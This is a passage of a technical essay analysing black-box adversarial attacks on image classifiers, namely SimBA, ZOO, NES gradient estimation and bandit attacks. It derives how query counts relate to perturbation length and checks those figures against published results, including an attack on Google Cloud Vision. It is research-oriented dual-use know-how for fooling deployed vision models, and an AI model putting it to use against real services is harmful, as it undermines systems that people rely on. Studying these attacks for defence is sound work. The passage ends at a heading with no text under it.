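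In the running example, 10,000 queries allow about 6,667 steps. These give an alignment of 0.168, so the perturbation must have a length of 1/0.168, or about 6. The best of 10,000 draws without feedback would need a length of 101.

Trying the opposite sign after a failure helps because it is certain to work on a linear margin, whereas a fresh direction works only half the time. An attacker who always drew a fresh direction after a failure would keep 5,000 steps out of 10,000 and need a length of 6.9. An attacker who trusted linearity completely could skip the second query, since the first query's result determines the second's, and would get 10,000 steps and a length of 4.9.

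Even with unlimited queries, SimBA on single colour values reaches an alignment of only about 0.80, the same as the one-step sign attack. Once it has used all d values, it has changed each by μ in the direction that lowers the margin, which is the sign attack with e = μ. A partial run is in effect a sign attack on a random subset of the coordinates.

### How long the steps can be

On an exactly linear margin, the attacker can choose any step size μ. The number of steps needed to reach the boundary is r* divided by μ·√(2/(πd)), so halving μ doubles the number of steps and shortens the final perturbation by a factor of √2. In the running example, μ is 0.073 for 6,667 steps.

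Curvature of the score surface puts a limit on the step size. Bergou and colleagues analyse a method that always queries both signs and moves to the best of the three points, counting the current one. For Gaussian directions with an average squared length of 1, they show that the expected drop per step is at least

μ·‖g‖·√(2/(πd)) − L·μ²/2

The first term is the linear gain from above, and the second is the possible error when the smoothness constant is L. The guarantee holds only while μ is less than 2‖g‖·√(2/(πd))/L. With the best step size, the guaranteed drop is ‖g‖²/(πdL), so the number of queries grows in proportion to d. The comparable bound on queries grows with d² for older methods, which may have to test every direction in a fixed set before moving.

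For steps that change a single colour value, Bergou and colleagues give an average slope of ‖g‖₁/d. This equals the earlier figure if the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution. The slope is smaller than that figure if a few pixels hold most of the gradient, because most random steps change pixels that barely affect the score.

The guarantee is very conservative. With the invented value L = 0.1 from the first section, it covers steps in the running example only up to about 0.04, less than the 0.073 used above. But L measures how much the surface bends in the direction where it bends most. The average bend over random directions can be much smaller, and if the surface bends in only one of d perpendicular directions, the average is d times smaller. SimBA depends on how straight the score is along the directions it draws, which we can check.

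### SimBA's own measurements

Guo and colleagues stepped along random directions on ResNet-50, using whichever sign lowered the true class's probability more, and plotted the change in that probability against the step size. The average change was almost linear, and steeper for low-frequency waves than for pixels. This supports the derivation, although an average over many directions can look straight even when the individual curves bend.

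The reported length is a more demanding test of the linear formula. With SimBA's step size of μ = 0.2 and adversarial distances of 0.11 to 0.17, the formula predicts between 270 and 410 steps and a final length of 3.3 to 4.1. SimBA's average length on ImageNet was 3.98. The agreement is better than I expected, since the distances are medians from different images and networks. It suggests that the gains from individual steps continue to add up out to more than twenty times the adversarial distance.

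If the score were exactly linear, nearly every direction would have a sign that lowers it. In Guo and colleagues' plot, 98% of the low-frequency directions had such a sign, but only 73% of the pixel directions did.

The conversion from logits to probabilities can't cause these failures. The true class's probability is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(other class's logit − true class's logit) over all the other classes. If the logits were linear, S would curve upwards along any line, so at least one of the two signs would raise S and lower the probability. The failures must come from nonlinearity inside the network or from how the software handles the numbers.

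Bending seems more likely to be the main cause. If the slopes along pixel directions follow a normal distribution, 27% of them are smaller in size than 0.35 standard deviations, and the average size is 0.80. Both signs would therefore fail in 27% of directions if the upward bend were about 43% of the average linear change. For the low-frequency waves, the same calculation gives only 3%.

A pixel step and a low-frequency step of the same length also affect the network's first layer very differently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel step of 0.2 changes one colour value by 51 brightness levels. The few units connected to that pixel receive a large change in input and may cross from one linear piece to another. A low-frequency step of length 0.2 spreads over the whole picture and changes each colour value by less than half a level.

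Numerical effects could add to the failures. If the software clips pixel values at black and white, brightening a white pixel does nothing. If the probability is extremely close to 1, rounding can erase a tiny change in it. Both effects would be worse for single pixels than for low-frequency waves, which barely change any one pixel and tend to change the score more. Measuring the logits on unclipped images would distinguish these effects from bending.

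Guo and colleagues also report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, close to the predicted 1.5. This is weaker support than it looks, because if 27% of directions fail with both signs, each of those uses two queries without producing a step, and a kept step must take at least 1.7 queries on average. The reported figure may count every direction tried as an update, including the discarded ones.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that each kept step takes even more queries. The average perturbation length was 2.04, which corresponds to about 104 kept steps of 0.2, but the average attack took 322 queries, or about three per kept step. A few very hard images can't explain the gap, since the median was 297 queries. Either the attacker discards many more directions over a whole attack than predicted, or cutting off pixel values shortens many of the steps. The linear account therefore predicts the length of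 the perturbation better than the number of queries.

### Low frequencies are faster on most images

In the low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT, the directions are the waves of the discrete cosine transform. Guo and colleagues started with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and added another 1/32 whenever they ran out of directions. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly.

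| Attack | Median queries | Average queries | Average length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Any wrong class, low-frequency | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Chosen wrong class, pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Chosen wrong class, low-frequency | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

These were very low query counts in 2019. When any wrong class counted as success, the strongest earlier attack in the SimBA paper's comparison averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5% of the images. Later methods such as Square Attack reduced the counts further. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) built their *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* on SimBA's published code.

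How easily the attack succeeds also depends on the target network. DenseNet-121 was about as easy to fool as ResNet-50, but some images needed more than 10,000 queries on Inception v3. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a short list of labels with their probabilities. They tried to remove the top three labels from the results for each of 50 images, and succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries.

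The low-frequency version had the lower median query count in both settings, but it failed more often. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, it still had not succeeded on some images after 60,000 queries. The paper reports this share as about 2.5% in one place, but the success rate in its table implies 3.5%. These hard cases help explain why the low-frequency version's average query count was higher than the pixel version's, even though its median was much lower.

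Both effects depend on ρ, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the allowed frequencies. The average slope along the m allowed directions is higher by a factor of √(ρ·d/m), the same factor as for random noise, so the margin falls faster at first. But the attacker cannot use the part of the gradient outside the allowed frequencies, so the alignment is only about 0.80·√ρ after all m directions have been used. A search over all d directions passes that level after ρ·d steps.

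We can estimate ρ from the lengths in the table. At a fixed step size, the squared length is proportional to the number of kept steps, so the pixel version kept about (3.98/3.06)², or 1.7, times as many steps as the low-frequency version. If the lowest eighth means an eighth in each direction, then d/m = 64 and ρ is about 0.04. That is about a tenth of the rough estimate of 0.4 from the attack with access to the weights. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a few strong waves could hold most of the low-frequency gradient, and SimBA's random draws would usually miss them.

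In the running example, where ρ = 0.04, the low-frequency attacker uses up all 2,352 directions after about 3,500 queries. Its alignment is then 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the pixel attacker after the same number of queries. If the low-frequency attacker adds no more frequencies, the pixel attacker catches up after about 9,000 queries, or sooner on an image with a smaller ρ.

Tighter restrictions on the frequencies make the limit on the success rate easier to see. In their earlier work on low-frequency perturbations, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the network's weights, so a failure could not be due to a shortage of queries. The attack succeeded on every image when restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, on 95.5% with the lowest sixteenth, and on 56% with the lowest thirty-second, which leaves only 147 dimensions.

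Using low frequencies helps less on small images. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency version needed slightly more queries than the pixel version, an average of 353 compared with 322, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the images' lower dimension. They suggest choosing the frequency range separately for each large image.

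## Estimating the gradient from random probes

SimBA keeps a step if the score falls and discards it otherwise, without using the size of the drop. An attacker who records the size of each change can estimate the gradient and move against the estimate. This is a form of zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

### One coordinate at a time

The most direct method measures the slope along each colour value separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used a pair of queries for each coordinate:

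ĝᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ))/(2h)

Here eᵢ is the direction that changes only coordinate i, and h is 0.0001. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so d = 268,203 and one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. Measuring f(x) once and comparing every other query with it reduces this to 268,204. Even a 64 by 64 image needs 24,576 paired queries per gradient, and an attack may take hundreds of steps.

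Chen and colleagues therefore estimated only part of the gradient at each step. Their attack picked a coordinate at random, measured the slope along it with two queries and updated that coordinate immediately. In practice, it handled 128 coordinates at a time. For large images, they first searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which they enlarged to the size of the image, and moved to finer grids when progress slowed. They also sampled more often from the regions where the perturbation had already changed most.

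The attack uses logarithms of the probabilities, which Chen and colleagues call essential because trained networks often give one class nearly all the probability. Logarithms also let an attacker who sees the probabilities recover the difference between two classes' logits, apart from rounding. Each class's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by a sum that is the same for every class, so the sum cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another.

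Estimating the complete gradient takes about d queries, but an attack can succeed with far fewer. Suppose the attacker measures k randomly chosen coordinates of the gradient exactly and moves only along those. On average, these coordinates account for k/d of the gradient's squared length, so the step's alignment with the gradient is about √(k/d). The best direction in a random k-dimensional subspace has about the same alignment.

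### Gaussian smoothing

Random probes move every coordinate at once. The theory behind them starts from a blurred version of the score. Let u be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and define

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + σu) over all u

The value of the smoothed function at x is the average score of noisy copies of x. Its gradient is easy to find, because moving x changes only how likely each noisy copy is. The density of a copy y is proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2σ²)), and the logarithm of this density changes with x at the rate (y − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. The gradient of the average is therefore

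∇f_σ(x) = average of f(x + σu)·u/σ

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side from queries alone. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give two other forms with the same average:

one-sided: (f(x + σu) − f(x))·u/σ

paired: (f(x + σu) − f(x − σu))·u/(2σ)

The one-sided form is valid because u averages to zero, so subtracting a constant score does not change the estimate's average. The paired form is valid because u and −u are equally likely.

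The subtraction removes a large source of noise with one extra query at x. In the running example, f(x) = 1 and the slope along u is typically about 1 in size. With σ = 0.001, the first form multiplies each direction by a weight of about 1,000, and the slope contributes only about 1 of that. The rest is noise a thousand times larger than the signal, and averaging it away would take about a million times as many probes.

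*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* applied this estimator to image classifiers, calling it natural evolution strategies (NES). Each step tries 25 random directions, both forwards and backwards, with σ = 0.001, which takes 50 queries. The attacker averages the paired terms, changes every colour value by 0.01 according to the sign of the estimate, and clips the result to the l-infinity budget. On Inception v3 with a budget of 0.05, the attack reached a randomly chosen wrong class for 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median was 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

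### The alignment of k probes

On a linear margin, a probe along u measures g·u exactly, so the estimate from k probes is

ĝ = (1/k)·Σ (g·uᵢ)·uᵢ

Split each uᵢ into a part along g and a part perpendicular to it. The parts along g always add up, because each has the same sign as its measured slope. Their average contribution has length ‖g‖. The perpendicular parts point in random directions. Each term has a perpendicular length of about ‖g‖·√(d − 1), and averaging k of them reduces this by a factor of √k. The estimate therefore contains the true gradient plus a perpendicular error that is √((d − 1)/k) times as long, which gives

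alignment ≈ √(k/(k + d − 1)) ≈ √(k/d) when k is much smaller than d

An attacker with 10,000 queries uses one on the original image and 9,999 on one-sided probes. The estimate's alignment with the true gradient is 0.25, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length 4.0.

Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the attacker can improve the estimate slightly by using least squares to correct for their overlap. The corrected estimate is the shortest vector that reproduces every measured slope. It is the projection of the gradient onto the space the probes span, and its alignment with the gradient is 0.26.

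| Method, 10,000 queries on a linear margin | Alignment | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single random draw | 0.01 | 101 |
| SimBA, trying the second sign after a failure | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| Paired probes | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Random steps with the sign inferred from one query | 0.21 | 4.9 |
| One-sided probes, simple average | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| One-sided probes, least squares | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Access to the weights | 1 | 1 |

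Using the size of each change, and not just its sign, shortens the perturbation by only about a fifth. Paired probes do worse than sign-only steps here, because on a linear margin the second query of each pair gives no new information.

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the estimator in the same way, as finite differences along the first k directions of a nearly perpendicular random basis. It analyses the estimate with a bound under which the gradient keeps almost the same length when projected onto the random directions. That bound applies to the list of measured slopes, suitably scaled. The estimate itself is about √(d/k) times as long as the true gradient, roughly 100 times for 25 directions on Inception v3, and almost all of the extra length is error. The extra length does no harm in an attack that uses only the signs of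 the estimate, but the bound doesn't show that a few probes find the gradient.

### One large estimate or many small ones

The attacker can use all the probes at the original image and then take one step, or take a step after every few probes and estimate the gradient again at the new image. If the margin is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the small estimates add up to the large one. A fresh query at the current image before each batch of 50 one-sided probes uses 2% of the queries and therefore reduces the alignment by about 1%.

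Attackers often give every step the same length. This discards a little more information, because batches that measure steep slopes then count the same as batches that measure shallow ones. Fixing the length loses about 0.5% with batches of 50 probes, 6% with batches of four and 20% with a single probe. With one probe per step, the attacker moves a fixed distance along u or −u, depending on the sign of the slope. This is the sign-only search from the table, so random search and gradient estimation are two ends of one family of methods.

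Taking many small steps also helps on a real network because each new estimate reflects the gradient at the current image. We can check the formula against an NES attack that Ilyas and colleagues tested with an l2 budget, ten samples per step and steps of length 0.3. For adversarial distances of 0.11 to 0.17, the formula predicts 900 to 1,900 queries on Inception v3, depending partly on whether a sample means one query or a pair. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, it predicts 700 to 1,400, assuming the images are 224 by 224 pixels.

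The successful attacks took 2,938 queries on average on Inception v3, 2,193 on ResNet-50 and 1,244 on VGG-16. Within the limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 34.4%, 10.1% and 11.6% of the images respectively. The formula gives the right scale but predicts too few queries, probably by a factor of about two on Inception v3 and ResNet-50. A few very hard images may explain part of the gap, because they raise the average above the typical value. *NATTACK* (2019) also reports that NES performs differently across networks, and suggests that the gradient estimates become unstable on networks whose scores are not smooth.

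### Why a poor estimate is enough

An attack can succeed with a poor gradient estimate, so even an alignment of a few hundredths may still be useful. In the one-step experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, knowing the correct sign for 20% of the coordinates was enough to fool the network on more than 60% of the images.

The same scale applies when the attacker takes the sign of a gradient estimate made from k random probes. Each sign is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, especially where the gradient is large. If the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution, the expected drop in a linear margin is the same as if a share √(k/d) of the signs were correct and the rest random. For d = 150,528, matching the 20% experiment takes about 6,000 probes. A single step of the NES attack on Inception v3 uses 25 directions, which corresponds to a correct share of only 1%, and the attack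 makes up for this by taking hundreds of steps.

Measuring coordinates one by one is much less efficient under an l-infinity budget. To know 20% of the signs for certain, the attacker must measure 20% of the coordinates, which takes about 30,000 queries. Measuring k coordinates gives a share of k/d, whereas k random probes give √(k/d). Random probes do better because each one gives a little information about every coordinate, and the l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every coordinate by the full amount. Under an l2 budget, both methods reach the same alignment, √(k/d).

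This matters for the claim in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than coordinate-wise estimation. The paper does not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises the l2 length of the perturbation, while NES only has to keep it within an l-infinity limit. On a 299 by 299 image, changing every coordinate by 0.05 gives an l2 length of 26, well over a hundred times the typical adversarial distance, so some of the claimed reduction in queries must come from NES's easier goal.

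*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) used at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO at the same level of distortion. The earlier version (2018) describes two changes made at once: the method probes random directions instead of coordinates, and it searches a smaller space that an autoencoder or simple resizing maps back to a full image. Since random directions gain nothing over coordinates under an l2 budget on a linear margin, the smaller space probably accounts for much of the improvement.

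The 20% experiment is weaker evidence for linearity than it first appears. If the margin were linear, even this poor step would lower it by 20 to 40 times the amount needed to misclassify an image at the median adversarial distance. The attack should therefore have succeeded on nearly every image, but it failed on up to 40% of them. At a budget of 0.05, the original gradient still gives a useful direction, but it greatly overestimates how much the margin falls.

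### Least squares and the limit on accuracy

Ilyas and colleagues treat the attacker's task as a linear regression. Each probe measures the slope along a known direction, which gives one equation in the d unknown coordinates of the gradient. When the number of probes k is far below d, infinitely many vectors satisfy all the equations, and least squares picks the shortest. The paper proves that the NES estimate is almost equivalent to the least-squares estimate and that least squares is optimal. These results imply that nobody can do much better than NES without further information.

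The equivalence is correct, but their bound does not establish it at realistic sizes. For d = 300,000 and k = 100, the theorem bounds the difference between the two estimates' inner products with the gradient by 1.25·‖g‖². The inner products themselves are only about (k/d)·‖g‖², or 0.0003·‖g‖², so the bound allows a difference thousands of times larger than either of them. With ten probes, the bound is 0.5·‖g‖² and the inner products are about 0.00003·‖g‖². The bound is loose partly because the proof treats a sum of k terms as if it had d terms. The alignment formulas above show the equivalence more simply. They differ by a factor of √(d/(d + k)), a difference of less than 0.02% for 100 probes.

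The optimality results also depend on assumptions. If the measurement errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. An unbiased estimator must equal the true gradient on average, whatever that gradient is. This is impossible when the attacker has probed fewer than d directions, so the result applies only once k reaches d. For smaller k, Ilyas and colleagues cite an older theorem that the shortest solution has the least variance among estimators that reproduce all the measurements. Both results take the directions as given.

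Suppose the margin is linear and its gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. After n queries, the attacker knows the margin's slope along at most n − 1 independent directions. The part of the gradient perpendicular to these directions is equally likely to point either way, so guessing at it gains nothing on average. The best direction is therefore the gradient's projection onto the probed space, as in least squares. Each new independent direction captures 1/d of the gradient's squared length on average, even if the attacker chooses it after seeing the earlier answers, because the unseen part is still equally likely to point anywhere in the unprobed space.

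This gives a lower bound on the number of queries:

average squared alignment ≤ (n − 1)/d

In the running example, an attacker who wants a perturbation no longer than twice the adversarial distance needs an alignment of 0.5. That takes about d/4, or 37,600 queries, whatever the method. With 10,000 queries, no method can achieve an average alignment above 0.26, and averaging one-sided probes reaches 0.25. Attackers can beat this limit only if they know something about the gradient in advance, and bandit attacks use such knowledge.

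### How long a probe should be

A very short probe changes the score too little to measure, and a long one runs into curvature. Suppose the random error in each measured difference is ν times as large as the typical change caused by the slope. The errors add perpendicular noise to the estimate and reduce its alignment to

√(k/d)/√(1 + ν²)

An error as large as the signal doubles the number of probes the attacker needs, and an error ten times as large as the signal multiplies it by about a hundred. If the score is rounded so coarsely that every probe returns the same value, the attacker learns nothing from the probes.

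Random probes change the margin much more than single-coordinate probes do. If the coordinates of u are standard normal, the typical change in the margin is σ·‖g‖. With NES's σ of 0.001 and an adversarial distance of 0.15, this is about 0.7% of the margin. ZOO's pixel probe of 0.0001 typically changes the margin by less than two millionths of its value. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so rounding inside the network can distort such a small difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that an attack doesn't need an accurate gradient.

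Input rounding is another obstacle. If a service accepts only 8-bit images, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, changes only the 5% of colour values where it exceeds half a level. The probe still works if the attacker rounds it before sending and uses the rounded displacement in the estimate. A pixel probe of 0.0001 would round to zero.

Curvature limits the length from the other side. Near x, the score along a random direction is approximately

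f(x + σu) ≈ f(x) + σ·(g·u) + σ²·(uᵀHu)/2

where H is the Hessian, the d by d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score surface bends in every direction. The average of uᵀHu is the trace of H, the sum of its curvatures along d perpendicular directions. A probe of length s therefore bends away from the straight line by an average of

(s²/2)·(trace of H)/d

The trace divided by d is the average curvature, which equals the smoothness constant L only if the surface has the same curvature in every direction.

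The worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical error. Take ‖g‖ = 1 and the invented value L = 0.1 from the first section. For d = 150,528 and σ = 0.001, a probe is about 0.39 long and its typical signal is 0.001. The worst-case error bound is 0.0075, more than seven times the signal, which would suggest that the probe is useless. But if the surface bends in only one of the d directions, the average error is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If it bends upwards in half of the directions and downwards in the other half, the average error is zero and the typical error is about 3% of the signal.

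Only a surface that bends the same way in most directions causes serious trouble. If all the curvatures equal 0.1, every one-sided probe has the same error of about 0.0075, and the attacker needs nearly 60 times as many probes. Pairing solves this problem. The bend is the same for u and −u, so it cancels exactly when the attacker subtracts one score from the other:

f(x + σu) − f(x − σu) ≈ 2σ·(g·u)

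The remaining error comes from third-order terms. Pairing halves the number of directions, so it is worthwhile once the average bend is larger than the signal. The NES attack always uses pairs. Its probes on Inception v3 are about 0.52 long, at least three times the typical adversarial distance. They can still measure a slope because random directions rarely lead towards a nearby boundary.

Lengthening a one-sided probe reduces the measurement error relative to the signal but increases the error from curvature by the same factor. The best length makes the two errors equal. An attacker can't calculate this length in advance without knowing the curvature, and Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

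### Newer estimators

Some recent estimators get part of the benefit of pairing without the extra queries. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that the one-sided Gaussian estimator is identical to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method which tries random actions and weights each one by how much its reward exceeds a baseline. In the gradient estimator, the random displacement is the action and f(x) is the baseline.

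ZoAR replaces f(x) with the average score of recent probes. This makes almost no difference on a linear margin, because subtracting the average of K probes leaves K − 1 independent slopes, the same number that K − 1 ordinary probes and one query at x would give. It can help a lot on a curved surface. All the probes share the average bend, so their average score includes it, and subtracting that score removes the bend without a second query for each direction. The random variation in the bend remains, but it was at most about 3% of the signal in the example above.

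ZoAR also reuses the probes from earlier steps in each new estimate. Qiu and colleagues report faster convergence in tests that include a black-box attack, and say that the new baseline alone improves results substantially. Reuse improves the estimate at each step, but successive estimates then share much of their information. On a linear margin, the final perturbation still lies in the space spanned by all the probes, so its average squared alignment cannot exceed (n − 1)/d.

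Other work estimates the curvature itself. Adding the scores of a pair and subtracting twice the score at x gives σ²·(uᵀHu), so three queries measure the curvature along one direction. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines an averaged baseline with reused queries to estimate the full Hessian and its inverse with less variance. Estimating every entry of the Hessian with naive finite differences would take on the order of d² queries, more than 20 billion for a 224 by 224 image. To choose a probe length, an attacker needs only the trace, which is the average of the measured curvatures.

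### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed methods that search along random Gaussian directions. These methods usually need at most d times as many iterations as methods that use the gradient, where d is the number of dimensions. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved this for convex functions (those that never curve downwards along any line), whether smooth or nonsmooth.

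We can see where the factor d comes from by looking at one step. Suppose the attacker measures one slope and moves by −η·(g·u)·u, where η sets the step size. The estimate points along the gradient on average, but its average squared length is (d + 2)·‖g‖². With smoothness constant L, the expected drop is therefore at least

η·‖g‖² − L·η²·(d + 2)·‖g‖²/2

The best choice of η guarantees a drop of ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)), compared with ‖g‖²/(2L) for a step along the exact gradient. Accept-or-reject search guaranteed a drop of ‖g‖²/(πdL), which is smaller by a factor of about 1.6 because it uses only the signs. Averaging k probes before each step multiplies the guaranteed drop by almost k when k is far below d, so in this analysis too the attacker loses little by taking many small steps.

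The factor d is a worst case. Each step points in a random direction, so on a quadratic surface the expected curvature along it depends on the trace of H rather than on d times L. If the surface curves strongly in only a few hundred directions, the method is slower than exact gradients by a factor of a few hundred, even for an image with 150,528 coordinates.

The theorems don't guarantee a successful attack, because a network's margin is not convex. Chen and colleagues describe a weaker result for nonconvex functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate. The search converges to a point where the gradient is zero, with an extra error that disappears as the probes get shorter, but the margin at that point may still be positive. Gaussian smoothing makes even a network built from linear pieces infinitely differentiable, but with short probes the smoothness constant L can be too large to be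 useful. If no slope exceeds 1 and σ = 0.001, the general bound on L is about 800.

The theorems also concern the number of steps and place no limit on how far the image moves. On an exactly linear margin, one probe and one very long step would reach the boundary. An attacker needs thousands of queries there only because the perturbation's length is limited.

### A fixed cost per step does not mean a fixed accuracy

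Papers on random-direction estimators often mention that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image. For example, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack a model that reads scanned documents and returns text. They estimate the gradient from four pairs of probes per step, scoring each probe by how similar the returned text is to the original. They describe the estimate as aligned with the true gradient and the number of queries as independent of d.

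The attacker chooses the number of queries per step, so it can stay fixed as images get larger, but the estimate becomes less accurate. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, four directions give an alignment of about 0.036. For a page of 1024 by 1024 pixels, where d is about 3.1 million, they give 0.0011. Over 20 steps, the attack uses 80 directions, which brings the total alignment on such a page to only 0.005.

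Image size matters less under an l-infinity budget of e, because the l2 length available to the attacker grows with √d while the alignment falls as 1/√d. On a linear margin the two effects cancel, and the possible drop is about 0.8·e·√k·‖g‖ for any d. If the adversarial distance is also the same, the attacker needs no more probes for a large image than for a small one. The NES results in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* are roughly in line with this. The attack averaged 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10 and 24,780 on ImageNet, a fivefold increase for 87 times as many coordinates. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two networks also differ in design and number of classes. The effects cancel only if the margin stays linear over a distance that grows with √d, and they don't cancel under an l2 budget.

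Sun and colleagues also used an l-infinity budget, 8/255, but none of the nine pages in their main pilot test met their criterion for success. Low alignment is one possible cause. Another is that the returned text can stay the same under many small changes to the image, so the attacker measures a slope of zero. The model's input also passes through 8-bit rounding and JPEG compression, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge can erase a probe's signal.

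## Bandit attacks, which reuse earlier estimates and image structure

With 10,000 queries on a linear margin, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the gradient cannot average an alignment above 0.26. But real attackers have an estimate of the gradient from a few steps earlier, and they know that the input is a photograph, in which neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. Ilyas and colleagues designed an attack that uses both facts and takes its structure from bandit optimisation.

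### Choosing an action and seeing only its cost

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who pulls one lever learns only what that lever pays. Similarly, in each round of a bandit problem, the player chooses an action and sees only the loss from that action. The losses may change between rounds, so the player keeps a record of what they learned in earlier rounds.

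The attack builds on the version of the bandit problem in Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, where the action is a vector and the losses are convex functions. In their example, a company divides its advertising between d channels every week and learns only its total profit. It can't try two budgets in the same week, so it can't compare them to find a slope. Their method therefore measures only one loss per round and uses the random-probe estimate without subtracting a second measurement, although this makes the estimate much noisier. An attacker has an easier task because it can query the same image twice.

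### The attack, round by round

In the attack, the action is a guess at the gradient. The attacker wants to raise the training loss J, so here g stands for the gradient of J. The running record is a vector v, called the latent vector, which serves as the current guess. Its cost is −g·v/‖v‖, which is lowest when v points along g. Under an l2 budget, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u with a length of about 1.
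2. Query the loss at x + c(v + δu) and at x + c(v − δu). Here c is a short probe length, and δ sets how far the probes stray from the guess.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first, divide by cδ, and multiply u by the result. Call this vector Δ.
4. Replace v with v + ηΔ, where η is a learning rate.
5. Move the image a distance h along v, and pull it back if it has left the budget.

The published pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would turn the guess away from the gradient.

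Here is one round with four pixels and invented numbers. The true gradient, which the attacker can't see, is g = (2, 1, −1, 0), and the loss is exactly linear with J(x) = 1. The attacker's current guess, v = (1, 0, 0, 0), has an alignment of 0.82 with g. The attacker draws u = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and uses c = δ = η = 0.1.

The two queries return losses of 1.22 and 1.18. The difference of 0.04, divided by cδ = 0.01, is 4, so Δ = (2, 2, −2, 2). The new guess is (1.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2), which has an alignment of 0.92. It now has the correct signs for the second and third pixels. It also has a positive value for the fourth pixel, which has no effect on the loss, and only later rounds can correct that value. With h = 0.5, the image moves by (0.48, 0.08, −0.08, 0.08) and the loss rises by 1.12.

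Under an l-infinity budget, every coordinate of v has to stay between −1 and 1. The attacker converts each coordinate to a probability p = (v + 1)/2, multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(2ηΔ), and converts back. This is called an exponentiated gradient update. If v starts at zero, repeating the update gives

v = tanh(η · sum of all Δ so far)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. The image step uses only the signs of v, so for the same measurements, adding the Δs directly would move the image in the same way. The exponentiated form matters only because it limits how far the guess displaces the probes.

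### What the record adds on a linear margin

In the worked example, the guess v did not affect the measurement, because on any linear loss the losses at the two queries differ by 2cδ·(g·u), which does not depend on v. Each round is therefore an ordinary paired probe, and v is the running sum of the estimates.

In the running example, 5,000 rounds give a guess with an alignment of 0.18, the same as 5,000 paired probes without a record. The perturbation has a slightly lower alignment, about 0.15, because it is the sum of the steps along all the guesses, including the poor early ones. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length 6.8, compared with 5.6 for a single step along the final guess.

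On a linear margin, keeping a separate record of old measurements does not help the attacker. The perturbations in the earlier attacks were already sums of many small steps, and in that sense stored the old measurements too. Any benefit from a separate record must come from the budget or from the way a real gradient changes.

### The time prior

Ilyas and colleagues call the record a time-dependent prior. To justify it, they followed NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

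This measures how much the loss surface curves along the path. If the loss were exactly linear, the cosine would be 1. Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 differ by about 0.45 times that length, so the surface curves, but not enough to make the previous gradient useless. NES steps are poorly aligned with the gradient, so the measurement mainly describes curvature in nearly random directions. The surface could curve more along the gradient itself.

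A cosine of 0.9 between the gradients at neighbouring steps does not determine how long old measurements stay useful. If the gradient wobbles around a fixed direction, they stay useful throughout the attack. If it turns in a new random direction at every step, the cosine between gradients ten steps apart falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Even if the attacker weighted each old measurement optimally, the whole record would then be equivalent to only 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, steps of probes.

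The bandit attack gives old and new measurements equal weight. If the gradient turned by 90 degrees after 100 rounds and kept the same length, the attacker would need about 100 more rounds before the guess aligned as closely with the new gradient as with the old one. Until then, many of the image steps would be wasted.

This is less of a problem for two reasons. First, successive gradients remained correlated when Ilyas and colleagues lengthened the steps to 4.0, more than twenty times the median adversarial distances that Brendel and colleagues found. This fits a gradient that wobbles around a fixed direction better than one that drifts steadily. Second, if J is the usual cross-entropy loss and the other classes keep their relative shares, its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. The gradient is then 50 times longer at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99,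 so later measurements automatically count for more.

### The tiling prior

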